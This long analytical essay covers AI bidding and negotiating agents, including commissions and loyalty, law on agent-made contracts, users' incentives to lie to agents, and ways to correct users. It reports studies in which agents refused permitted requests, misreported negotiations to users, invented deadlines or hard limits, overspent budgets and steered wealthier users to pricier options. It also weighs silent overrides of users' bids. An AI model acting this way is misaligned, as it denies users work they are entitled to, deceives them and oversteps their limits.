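Suppose an auction platform offers the café owner a free bidding agent and takes 10% of the sale price from the seller. The table compares the platform's average income under this arrangement with what it would earn from a 10% share of the café owner's profit.

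| Bid | Her average profit before any fee | 10% of the price | 10% of her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $228 | $98 | $13.00 | $9.80 |
| $300 | $75 | $22.50 | $7.50 |

With a commission on the price, the provider earns more than twice as much if she bids $300 instead of $200, and it can truthfully say that it is respecting her preferences. A share of her profit would instead give the provider a small reason to disregard her dislike of risk and bid $200. A flat fee per auction isn't neutral either, because a user who loses has to pay again to bid again. A monthly subscription is closer to neutral, because the provider earns the same whatever she bids.

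The platform's commission would be a problem under the Restatement because the platform takes a benefit from a third party and, if it also acts for the seller, works for both sides of the same sale. The café owner can consent to either, but to get her consent the platform must act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect her judgement. One consent can cover a whole type of transaction, so the platform needn't ask before each auction. But a line about commission in the terms of service probably isn't enough if the platform knows she would earn more with a lower bid and doesn't tell her.

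Genasci Smith and colleagues think even complete disclosure is insufficient, because users can't see the options their agent rejected. They give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which doesn't tell users how it weighs Amazon's own products against others. Besides disclosure, they would require consent before certain high-stakes actions and forbid providers from steering users towards the provider's interests in ways that materially harm the user. A ban on steering wouldn't stop the platform from carrying out an order to bid $300, but it could apply if the platform encouraged such orders, for example by reporting missed profits after every losing bid and never reporting overpayments.

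They would also let providers use the data from an agent's work only to carry out that user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use. This could make it harder to correct a user's beliefs about the odds, because the records of how often a $200 bid wins may well come from other users' bids, and the provider would need those users' consent to use them.

Congress has not yet imposed any of these duties. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user". Under the draft, if the café owner orders a $300 bid and the platform collects its $22.50, a court would have to decide whether to measure the detriment in dollars or by what she wanted. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would allow a weaker rule, that an agent may serve a company as long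 as its users understand that it does.

### Who is bound by the agent's bid

The café owner may have to pay for what her agent buys. In the US, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. The seller can hold her to a $300 bid that she never saw, if ordinary contract law would enforce it.

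Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made in dealing with another party's software, if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct them. If the café owner types $3,000 instead of $300 into such a system when ordering from a seller, she can cancel the order, provided she reports the error promptly, returns the goods as instructed and hasn't benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

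Greenwood reads the section broadly and suggests that users may be able to cancel a purchase their own agent made without asking them to confirm it. The wording fits that case less well, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's software, not an error by the individual's own software. Under either reading, the section doesn't cover a $300 bid that she meant to place. Overestimating the competition is an error of judgement, and contract law rarely releases a buyer merely because a lower offer would have been enough.

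European law reaches similar results through the mandate. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that the software has no legal personality, and that its user is generally bound only by what it does within the authority she gave it. If she sets a limit of $300 and the agent bids $350, she can usually refuse to pay, unless the seller had reason to think the agent was authorised. Her remaining claims are against the provider. But the mandate protects her only from bids that are too high, because if the agent bids $200 against her orders and loses, there is no contract to undo.

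The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model laws, has proposed rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The assistant's actions would normally count as the consumer's own. Its supplier would have to disclose conflicts of interest and let the consumer set the criteria the assistant uses. A setting for attitude to risk would fit naturally among those criteria. The proposals are not binding, and they leave open what the supplier should do when that setting is based on a wrong estimate of the odds.

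### Putting loyalty into the contract

Greenwood doesn't want to wait for courts or legislatures. A provider can promise in its contract that its agent will disclose commissions, stay within spending limits and ask before buying, for example, and anyone can then test whether the agent does so. According to Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty*, care in the model contract includes flagging risks and explaining uncertainty, so an agent that followed the contract would tell the café owner about the odds.

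Greenwood tested the idea on 47 scenarios in April 2026. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with the contract's duties and a user's spending rules in its instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should do, and simpler checks tested for particular behaviour. The agent passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones.

In all seven failures, the agent refused a request it should have carried out. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority, although its instructions restricted only purchases. The same tendency could make an agent refuse the café owner's $300 bid in the name of care, leaving her without a grinder or an explanation of the odds. Newer models may be less prone to this.

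The successes are less informative than they look. The agent passed the check for offering confirmation in all 47 scenarios, including the Honda Civic one, where there was nothing to buy. Only three scenarios tested whether a commission influenced its advice. Greenwood did not score care separately, and the listed scenario topics, such as kickbacks, spending limits and tax filings, don't include a user who orders a lawful bid based on wrong odds. Even full marks would therefore not show how an agent would handle the café owner.

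Greenwood agrees with Genasci Smith and colleagues on most of what a loyal provider should do, but they differ over whether providers will promise it without a law. Greenwood's own survey gives some reason to doubt that they will, since none of the four consumer products came with such a promise. It is also unclear how much a single provider can promise. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape its behaviour, whereas agency law assumes one agent who owes undivided loyalty to one principal. A provider that promises to follow its users' choices could break that promise by switching to a model that gives more weight to their written prompts.

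### What lawyers could teach a negotiating agent

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic has been asking law firms for advice on how agents should negotiate. A Swedish account of the story cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who say the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other side (Colliander, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 2026). A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), reports that Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The company declined to comment.

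Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer with an overly cautious client must give candid advice but let the client decide whether to settle. If the car seller wanted to take $8,667, a lawyer who thought $9,000 was within reach would have to say so, then accept the $8,667 if the seller insisted. The rules also allow some bluffing. A lawyer may not lie about material facts, but a claim about the lowest price a client would accept doesn't normally count as a statement of material fact. An agent that followed these rules could call $9,300 its final price even if it would accept less.

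Fairness to the other side is harder to reconcile with loyalty. 凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for the company's staff, some agents knowingly accepted a book their user had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A human buyer who did this with a client's money would breach the duty of loyalty unless the client had agreed. The employees arguably had agreed, since the aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy, but the café owner has not agreed to let a rival have the grinder.

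According to the same account, Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document could record the user's attitude to risk and what the agent should do if the user seems to have the odds wrong. Users would need to check it carefully, because agents can misjudge what their users want. In Project Swap, agents that had chatted with their users for five minutes ranked pairs of books the same way as the users 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

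A signed mandate could also affect the bargaining. Rida describes a European digital identity wallet that can prove to a merchant what an agent may do, such as spend up to €100. A merchant who sees that limit learns the most the buyer will pay. A seller, however, could gain by proving that the agent has no authority to accept less than $9,300, because a visible commitment makes a bold agent effective. But under the Restatement, a principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if the two have agreed otherwise. A buyer who knows this can still ignore the agent and wait for the seller to give in.

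## Whether users tell the truth to an agent that corrects them

A signed mandate is only as reliable as the information the user puts in it. Suppose the café owner still wants to bid $300 for the grinder, but her agent changes every user's bid to the risk-neutral one, which against one rival is half of what the item is worth to the user. If she truthfully says the grinder is worth $400 to her, the agent bids $200, but she can get it to bid $300 by saying $600. Unlike users who struggle to say what they want, she knows what she wants and has a reason to hide it.

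The lie gets her the bid she wanted, but it could make her overpay later. If the agent keeps the $600 figure on file and a similar grinder comes up on eBay, where the best limit is close to the item's full value to the bidder, the agent will set her limit at $600. If a rival stops at $500, she would pay about $500 for a grinder worth $400 to her.

If the provider responded by discounting what users say, honest users would have to start exaggerating too. For example, if it assumed that everyone exaggerates by 50%, it would treat an honest user's $400 as $267 and bid $133.

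### How much a lie can gain

In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) asked whether a person does best by telling the truth to a statistical procedure that acts for them based on their report and data on other people. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) gives a general answer for agents that use a fixed rule to turn a user's report into an action.

In one of Dube's examples, a prudence rule caps bids at 40% of the value the user reports, although the best bid is half the true value. Suppose the café owner is indifferent to risk this time, so her best bid is $200. The rule lowers her bid to $160, and her average profit falls from $100 to $96. If she says the grinder is worth $500, 1.25 times its true value, the cap rises to $200 and her average profit returns to $100.

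No other lie would gain her more than $4. Dube proves that the limit for any such agent follows from what it does with an honest report:

1. Each report leads to one bid. Call every bid that some report leads to a reachable bid.
2. The report affects the result only through the bid, so choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable bid.
3. The best result she can get from any report is therefore the result of the best reachable bid.
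4. Subtracting the result of an honest report from both sides gives

most she can gain by lying = result of the best reachable bid − result of the bid after an honest report

Dube calls the right-hand side the agent's within-range regret. It is a shortfall in the user's payoff, not an emotion, so "gap" is a clearer name.

An honest report is the user's best choice exactly when the gap is zero, meaning that no other report would lead to a better bid. An agent with a gap of zero can still serve the user poorly. For example, an agent that always bids $50 has a gap of zero, because nothing the café owner says changes its bid, but it earns her only $44 on average.

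The gap also depends on the type of auction. If an agent bids whatever value its user reports, she has no reason to lie in a second-price auction, because her true value is the best bid. In a first-price auction, an honest user would pay her full value whenever she won and gain nothing, so the café owner should understate the grinder's value and report $200.

### What a rule has to give up

Dube proves that if a user has a single favorite bid, no rule for the agent can move her bid away from it when she reports honestly, let her get it with some other report, and still make honesty her best policy. If her favorite bid is $200, and an honest report leads to a different bid while some other report would lead to $200, she gains by making that other report.

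Under the 40% rule, the user can still get the agent to bid $200 by lying about what the grinder is worth, so she gains by lying. With a fixed ceiling of $160, whatever value she reports, she gains nothing by lying, but she can no longer bid $200. An honest user loses $4 on average under either design, and the designs differ only in how much of that loss a lie can recover. If the provider combined the 40% rule with a fixed ceiling of $180, an honest report would still lead to a bid of $160, but a lie could raise the bid to $180 and recover $3 of the loss.

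Whether users gain by lying also depends on when the agent applies the rule. It can work out the best bid as if there were no rule and then apply the rule to it, or it can choose the best of the bids the rule allows. Suppose the rule keeps 40 cents of every dollar bid above $40. If the café owner is honest, the agent settles on $200, the rule reduces this to $104, and her average profit falls to $77. If she exaggerates so much that the agent settles on $400, the most her rival could bid, the rule reduces that to $184 and she makes $99. An agent that instead chose the best bid up to $184 would bid $184 for an honest user, who could not do better by lying.

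Picking the best allowed bid removes a user's incentive to lie only if her report doesn't change which bids are allowed. If an agent picked the best bid of up to 40% of the reported value, it would bid $160 for a user who honestly reported $400, and she would gain by reporting $500 instead.

### A test on 25 language models

Dube measured the gap for 25 language models from five companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, who was equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 300. The instructions told the model to maximise the client's expected surplus and did not mention a cap. Each model bid once for each of 25 reported values between 50 and 650. Dube then clipped the bids with the rule just described, which keeps 40% of anything above 40. The results showed how much a client could gain by misreporting their value.

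Seventeen of the models bid half the reported value every time, up to the rival's maximum of 300, so their results were identical.

| True value | Most the client can gain by lying | Best report, as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| 150 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 200 | 4.32 | 1.88 |
| 250 | 8.67 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 14.40 | 2.00 |
| Average | 5.79 | 1.76 |

The average gap of 5.79 is about 15% of what the client would earn with the best bids and no cap. Across all 25 models, the gap ranged from 2.2 to 5.8, and the best report ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value. Small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which bid less accurately, had the smallest gaps, so using a more capable model would not solve the problem.

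Changing the auction didn't remove the incentive to lie either. Dube reran five of the models under second-price rules, where the models bid the reported value and clients would do best to report honestly if there were no cap. With the cap, the best report was still 1.54 times the true value on average. A hard cap of 40 removed the incentive for all 25 models, but clients lost 16.2 on average, nearly three times what they could gain by lying under the softer cap.

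To test the alternative to clipping, Dube had the same five models choose a bid from a menu of a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four chose half, so clients had nothing to gain by lying, while GPT-4o chose three quarters. Dube treats this as evidence that choosing among allowed bids keeps users honest. This evidence is weak because the menu always included an honest client's best bid, so the rule removed nothing that a client could have recovered by lying.

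Dube also tried telling the five models the formula for the cap so that they could allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did this almost perfectly, but the other three got the arithmetic wrong, and their gaps grew to between 9 and 14. A builder who wants an agent to work within a limit should therefore compute the allowed bids in ordinary code and let the model choose among them.

The experiment cannot show how often real users would lie. The auction was simplified, Dube imposed the cap, and no people took part. The 5.79 follows arithmetically once a model bids half the reported value. A real user would also have to discover the rule, which is hard for a café owner who buys a few machines a year and easier for an advertiser whose agent bids thousands of times a day.

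### When the rivals' agents react

Dube's calculation treats the rivals' bids as fixed. If the rivals also use agents that learn, a lie can change how those agents bid, and a user can then gain by misleading even an agent that makes no corrections. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, describe this as a second game, in which users choose what to tell their agents and the agents then play against one another.

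*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), a companion paper by Kolumbus and Nisan, applies the idea to auctions. Suppose two agents meet in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items, each worth $400 to one user and $500 to the other. If both users are honest, the $400 user always loses. If that user claims a value of $1,000, their agent soon learns to bid above $500 and always wins. The rival's agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it never learns to prefer high bids to low ones and keeps making both. In the paper's simulation, scaled up to these values, the user who lied paid about $270 on average for an item worth $400 to them.

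In first-price auctions, the same kind of agents settled on a price close to what the item was worth to the losing user, and no user gained by lying. In the same auctions, users of Dube's simple agent, which bids whatever value its user reports, can gain by lying. A builder therefore can't tell from the auction format alone whether users have a reason to lie.

Advertisers face a similar choice when they give an automated bidder a budget or a target cost per sale. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) show that advertisers can sometimes do better by lying, in both first-price and second-price auctions. For example, suppose two advertisers compete for four advertising slots in second-price auctions. One has a budget of 20 and may win only two slots if it reports this honestly. If it reports a budget of 10, both agents change their bids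 and it wins three. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition is intense for every slot.

The same reports can lead to more than one stable outcome, so whether lying helps an advertiser depends on which outcomes it compares. Alimohammadi and colleagues require the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of a lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, compare the worst outcomes of honesty and lying for advertisers they call risk-averse, and the best outcomes of each for those they call optimistic. They prove that, on either comparison, an advertiser in second-price auctions gains nothing by understating its target cost. When each agent has to bid the same multiple of every slot's value, they prove this only for two advertisers.

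This result should reassure cautious users less than it seems to, because "risk-averse" here means judging each report by its worst outcome, not having the café owner's taste for certainty or fear of regret. Liaw and Zhu also leave out budgets. In the example with the four slots, even an advertiser who looked only at worst outcomes would lie, because honesty can bring only two slots, while the lie always brings three.

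### Whose utility counts

Dube measures the gap by the user's own utility. If the café owner likes certainty so much that a $300 bid is worth $42 to her and a $200 bid only $25, an agent that bids $200 leaves a gap of $17 and is disloyal by Dube's definition.

If her caution is a mistake and she would be better off with the highest average profit, the same agent is serving her perfectly and her lie costs her $25 per auction. The theorem doesn't establish which description is right, because her utility is one of its assumptions. It does show that she has a reason to lie in both cases, since she acts on the attitude to risk she has. A provider that used the gap to test loyalty would rate its agent lower for correcting a user's taste even when the correction was good for her.

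Some agents act against their users' interests, which gives those users good reason to withhold information. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails and profiles of invented users and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request, and some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest. Blocking access to financial information largely removed the difference. A provider that notices users withholding information shouldn't assume that they are resisting a helpful correction.

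Mistaken odds can give a user a different reason to lie. Suppose the café owner has only a mild dislike of risk but believes that nobody bids under $168. The corrected bid of $228 is the best one by her own utility, so the gap is zero and she has nothing to gain by lying. But she thinks a bid of $228 wins about one time in four and a bid of $300 more than half the time, so she may claim that the grinder is worth $527 to get the higher bid.

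If the agent shows a user the auction records and she believes them, she corrects her mistake and no longer has a reason to lie. But if she simply prefers certainty, the records won't change that, and she still has a reason to lie unless the agent follows her preference or lets her openly override its bid.

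## Ways to correct a user, and how to check the result

A provider that thinks a user is about to make a mistake can tell her the odds, ask her to confirm, recommend a bid, set a default or impose a cap. It can also take over the decision, with or without telling her. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2012) describes a similar series of steps that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982. The steps were to warn people that they tend to make a certain error, describe the error, give them personal feedback and train them extensively. The alternative was to replace the person making the decision.

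The buyer from the worked example values an item at 60 and has two rivals, each equally likely to bid any amount up to 66.67. She tells her agent to "make sure we get it". Only a bid of 66.67 guarantees a win, and it would lose her 6.67 every time. If she chose the bid herself, she would bid 55, partly because she minds missing a profit (her β is 0.64) and partly because she thinks she has seven rivals. If she knew she had two, she would bid 46.

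In the table, the value to her is her average profit minus 0.64 times the profit she misses on average.

| Option | What the agent does | Resulting bid | Average profit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her that she has two rivals and how often each bid wins | 46, if she believes it | 6.67 | 5.2 |
| Ask for confirmation | Asks whether it should bid 55 | 55 | 3.40 | 3.2 |
| Advise | Recommends 46 and explains why | 46, if she follows the advice | 6.67 | 5.2 |
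| Set a default | Bids 46 unless she changes it | 46 | 6.67 | 5.2 |
| Cap | Refuses to bid more than 50 | 50 | 5.63 | 4.9 |
| Override openly | Bids 40 and tells her | 40 | 7.20 | 4.5 |
| Override silently | Bids 40 and tells her only whether she won | 40 | 7.20 | 4.5 |

Even the silent override to 40 leaves her better off by her own standards than the 55 she would have bid, and a provider could defend the override on that basis. But 46 suits her better than 40, and the agent may be able to get her to bid 46 with one message.

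### Telling her the odds and asking her to confirm

Informing the user is appropriate when she is mistaken about facts, and it leaves the decision with her. It requires little attention for one purchase, but far too much for an advertiser whose software bids thousands of times a day.

It may also change less than the table suggests. The Penn State students still bid too high when they could see their chance of winning, although they knew how many rivals they had and so didn't share this buyer's mistake. How an agent presents the facts could matter too. Herrmann and colleagues list eight laboratory experiments on software designed to reduce errors of judgement, five of which changed how the software displayed information. None of the eight dealt with attitudes to risk in auctions.

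Asking for confirmation suits purchases that are large or hard to undo. The buyer could stop an agent that had taken "make sure we get it" literally and was about to bid 66.67, but she wouldn't catch her own mistake, because 55 looks right to her. In a negotiation, asking also takes time and can show the other side that the agent's refusal isn't final.

Asking the user to confirm a deal helps only if the agent describes the deal accurately. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* reports 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight language models. In some of them, another model played a user who could talk to the agent and had to approve any deal. In about 13% of those runs, the agent told the user something that didn't match the negotiation or left out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept because the seller wouldn't lower the price, but the seller had never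 said so. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The buyer would be safer if ordinary software, rather than the model, filled in the price and the odds on her confirmation screen.

### Recommending a bid

Advice goes further than information because the agent works out what the user should do. It suits a user who can judge a recommendation but couldn't calculate one. The obvious risk is that she ignores it.

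In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) studied auctions for advertising space that the property website Zillow tried in some areas between 2012 and 2015. The bidders were local estate agents without bidding software, and Zillow suggested a bid whenever they logged in to change theirs. Many bid something else. Jalaly and colleagues estimated what the advertisements were worth to each bidder, then compared the bidder's results with what the suggested bids would have brought. About half of those who ignored the suggestions did worse as a result.

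Jalaly and colleagues attribute this to distrust of a tool that belonged to the platform, and conclude that the bidders would have been better off without the choice. The distrust seems reasonable to me as a starting point, since Zillow was also the seller. The other half of the bidders didn't lose by not following the tool. It aimed to get the most views for the budget rather than the highest profit, and it suggested one fixed bid although the best bid differed between weekdays and weekends. An estate agent who noticed this had good reason to ignore its suggestion.

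*Choose Your Agent* compares advice with full delegation. Players traded chips with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model proposed a move that the player could edit. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who couldn't veto the move. Players could also choose to play any turn without the model.

When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only the delegate seemed to help. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing all three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

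Players with an adviser sent 71% of its proposed trades unchanged. When they edited a trade, they made it smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach changed their offer only 31% of the time after hearing its comments. The model also took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn to answer, which left people little time to consider its proposal.

When an agent is supposed to carry out its user's attitude to risk, some of this editing is appropriate, because the user is choosing how much risk to take. The experiment counted only the money the group gained, so a player who gave up a few cents for a safer trade appeared to have made good advice worse.

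### Defaults and caps

A default is advice that takes effect if the user does nothing. It suits users who bid often and mostly agree with their agent. *Choose Your Agent* proposes a version for negotiations, which its experiment didn't test, where the agent shows the deal it intends to make and goes ahead unless the user vetoes it in time. If the buyer is asleep when her agent announces a bid of 46, the agent can't infer what she wants from her silence, and a provider that takes a commission could set defaults that take advantage of users who don't respond. If she feels she has to check every bid, the default saves her no effort.

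Automated investment advice is close to a default. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage gave its clients. The tool worked out a better mix of shares for each client, who could then make all the trades with one click. Afterwards, clients showed less of three common biases, though none disappeared: being quicker to sell shares that had risen than shares that had fallen, buying whatever had gone up recently, and trading mainly the best and worst performers in their portfolio.

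Clients might have started using the tool just as they were changing their habits anyway. To rule this out, D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's phone records from certain days when its advisers called clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and this confirmed the results. However, clients who answered could still have declined to use the tool, so the two groups may differ in more than whether they happened to pick up.

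Clients with few shares ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns after using the tool, but clients who already held more than ten traded more, paid more in fees, and did no better on average. D'Acunto and colleagues also point out that the fall in bias could be mechanical, because the tool's own trades don't have these biases. Similarly, if the buyer's agent bids 46 by default, her record will look like that of someone who knows the odds, even if she still believes she has seven rivals and would bid 55 tomorrow without the agent.

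A cap limits the damage from large mistakes and leaves smaller decisions alone. In a first-price auction for an item worth 60 to the user, a cap of 60 is easy to justify because neither a dislike of risk nor a fear of missing a profit can make a higher bid worthwhile. A cap of 50 corrects some of her error but, for a user with stronger regret, also overrides some of her actual preferences. If the cap rises with the value she reports, she also has a reason to exaggerate that value.

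Language models don't always obey a spending cap that appears only in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents never to exceed their budget, but the agents overspent in between 0.36% of cases (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.76% (the small model Qwen2.5-7B). o3 and o4-mini bargained better than GPT-4o-mini, yet each overspent in nearly 3% of cases. A provider can have the software that submits the bid or releases the payment refuse anything above the limit, so it needn't rely on newer models to obey the cap.

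### Changing the bid openly

An open override suits decisions that come too fast for a person to make, provided the user has agreed to the rule in advance. Online advertising is the main example. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (Pan, Kitts and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all major display advertising exchanges had switched from second-price to first-price auctions by 2020, most of them in the previous two years. Bidding the full value of an advertisement no longer left any profit, so software began to lower the bids, a practice called bid shading. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) treats bid shading as a necessary part of any bidding algorithm.

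Pan and colleagues worked at Verizon Media, which bought advertising space for clients. Their software estimates the chance that a bid of b wins as

F(b) = b^k / (c + b^k)

It learns k and c from a week of past wins and losses, and c varies with the web page, the device, the hour and other details. It then picks the bid with the highest average profit, which is the one where

(v − b) × k × (1 − F(b)) = b

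If the chance of winning is small, this gives a bid of v × k/(k + 1). That is the risk-neutral formula from the worked example, with k in place of the number of rivals.

Shading cut the price per advertisement to about 55% of what it had been. This overstates the benefit, because a lower bid also wins less often. If the buyer in the worked example lowered her bid from 60 to 40, the price she paid would fall by a third, but she would win 36% of auctions instead of 81%. Profit is a better measure, and the method earned advertisers 7% more profit than software that bid the most likely winning price. *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) describes a newer algorithm that Verizon Media also put into service. In a live test, it raised advertisers' return on their spending by 2.4% in campaigns that paid per view or per click, and by 8.6% in campaigns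 that paid per sale or similar result.

It matters who runs the software. Exchanges and other companies on the selling side offered shading too. One reported that it had lowered prices by 5%, and another by 25%. Pan and colleagues tried one such service and found that it lowered most bids to about 90% of their original level. They suspect the companies offering these services aim to keep advertisers winning about as often as before, and to lower bids just enough to keep them from leaving. Verizon Media was on the buyers' side and had its own product to promote, but the explanation fits the sellers' interests.

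Shading can also go too far. Software that bids its best guess of the winning price will guess too low about half the time and lose. *HOB* (2025), a paper on a newer bidding method, notes that even unbiased predictions of how far to lower a bid can lead to many lost auctions. An advertiser with plenty of similar auctions to come can accept these losses, but the buyer who wanted to "make sure we get it" can't if there is only one item.

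None of these methods asks how the advertiser feels about risk. For a large campaign that is reasonable, since the total hardly depends on any single auction. For a client who does care, a builder could put the ρ from the bidding formula into Pan and colleagues' equation:

(v − b) × k × (1 − F(b)) = ρ × b

A ρ below 1 raises the bid. The software would then correct the client's estimate of the odds but follow her attitude to risk.

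### Changing the bid in secret

Silently overriding the user lets the provider avoid an argument with her. But it disobeys her if she named a bid, and if she finds out, she has a reason to lie to the agent. It can also make her original mistake worse.

Suppose the agent bids 40 in every auction and lets the buyer believe that it bids 55. A bid of 55 would win 68% of the time, but she wins only 36%. If she knows how each rival bids and uses her results to estimate how many rivals there are, she will get about five, when there are two. Her results now appear to support her false belief, and she may ask for an even higher bid next time.

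A provider can also end up with silent overrides that nobody designed. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* measures how often agents told the other side that a user's flexible wish was a fixed condition. They did so in 3% of runs without a user present and 17% of runs with one. One user called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Presenting wishes as fixed did little to improve the results. A user who would rather have a modest deal than none is taking a risk she explicitly declined, and she can't tell because she sees only her own conversation with the agent.

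An agent has good reason to act without telling the user first only if she has asked not to hear about every bid.

### Agents that only take the heat out

The robo-adviser and the shading software are designed to correct the user. Each calculates a better choice and uses it instead of hers. Other agents follow the user's settings exactly but may still change her behaviour, because she is no longer at the screen.

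The best field evidence comes from Herrmann and colleagues, who had data on about 7,000 auctions at a German website in 2009 and 2010. Each bid cost €0.50, usually raised the price by one cent, and extended the countdown by 10 to 20 seconds. The last bidder won. In most of the auctions, a loser could still buy the item at a posted price minus the fees they had paid. Someone who had spent €20 on bids for an item posted at €100 could buy it for €80, which is a poor deal if another shop sells it for €75. The €20 is gone either way, and letting it influence the decision is called the sunk-cost effect.

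Users could bid by hand or use a bidding agent, which placed a set number of bids at random moments within a price range. Herrmann and colleagues looked at 3,153 cases in which buying the item after losing was a bad deal, judging by what the website paid other shops for it. Users bought anyway in 240 of them. Each extra bid by hand raised the odds of such a purchase (the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying) by about 10%, and each extra bid by the agent raised them by about 5%. Those who bought had placed an average of 67 bids. After that many bids, the odds were 533 times as high as with no bids if the user had bid by hand, and 62 times as high if the user had used the agent.

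The agent made no corrections: it spent the user's money as a person would have and left the user to decide whether to buy afterwards. Herrmann and colleagues think that people who bid by hand put in more time and effort and come to feel that the item is theirs. With fewer than 22 bids, the effect reversed and agent users were more likely to buy, perhaps because of the effort of setting up the agent, but such purchases were rare.

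These users chose when to use the agent. The analysis compares each person's behavior across occasions, so it accounts for stable differences in character. But it can't rule out that people bid by hand for the things they wanted most and would have bought those anyway. The result also weakens when the analysis uses Amazon's price, which was higher, to define a bad deal, although only 236 occasions remain in that version.

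Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015), in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions*, measured bidders' emotions with sensors that recorded heart rate and sweating. Each participant bid in 30 first-price auctions, with two rivals in each. Some faced other people, and the rest faced computers and knew it. The computers replayed bids that people had made a week earlier, so the competition was the same. Just before participants bid on the more valuable items, their heart rates were 3.9% above resting level against people and 1.8% above it against computers. Participants also bid about 3 points less against computers, for items worth between 11 and 110 points.

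The data don't support the conclusion that calmer people bid less, or that an agent can lower a user's bids by calming her. Among participants who faced people, the more excited bidders bid less, and among those who faced computers, excitement made no difference. The experiment suggests that the wish to beat another person is part of what drives bids up. Bidding through an agent may not remove that wish, because the user still has human rivals, while the participants who faced computers were bidding against software.

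Delegating her sealed bid is unlikely to correct her mistake by itself. She gives one instruction in advance, and an agent that carries out "make sure we get it" will repeat the mistake in its bid. Delegation is more likely to help in sales where people watch the price rise.

### Checking a working agent

Whichever option a provider picks, it has to check whether the agent does what it should. Good average profits aren't enough to show this, since an agent can earn them by ignoring what its users want.

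A better standard is what users choose when they know the facts and have had time to think. The provider could show the buyer several possible bids, with the chance of winning and the average profit for each, ask her to choose, and ask again a week later. It should do this before she sees the agent's recommendation, or it will count her acceptance of a default as proof that the default was right. It should also compare the agent with one that knows nothing about her, since such an agent already matched 65% of choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Finally, it should weight the agent's errors by how much worse off they leave the buyer. By her own standards, a bid of 43 instead of 46 leaves her 0.2 worse off, while a bid of 55 leaves her 2.0 worse off.

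The next check is to change only ρ, the agent's setting for the user's attitude to risk. In a second-price auction for an item worth 60, the bid should stay at 60 whether ρ is 1 or 0.61. Several older models failed a similar test when researchers told them to be cautious. The provider also needs to test a first-price auction, where the same change should raise the bid from 40 to 46, because an agent that ignores ρ would pass the second-price test.

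Tests of spending limits should concentrate on limits that are hard to keep. Zhu and colleagues' agents never overspent when their budget was at or above the retail price. They overspent when the budget was low and the right move was often to walk away. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If an agent overspends 1% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it won't overspend in any of 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

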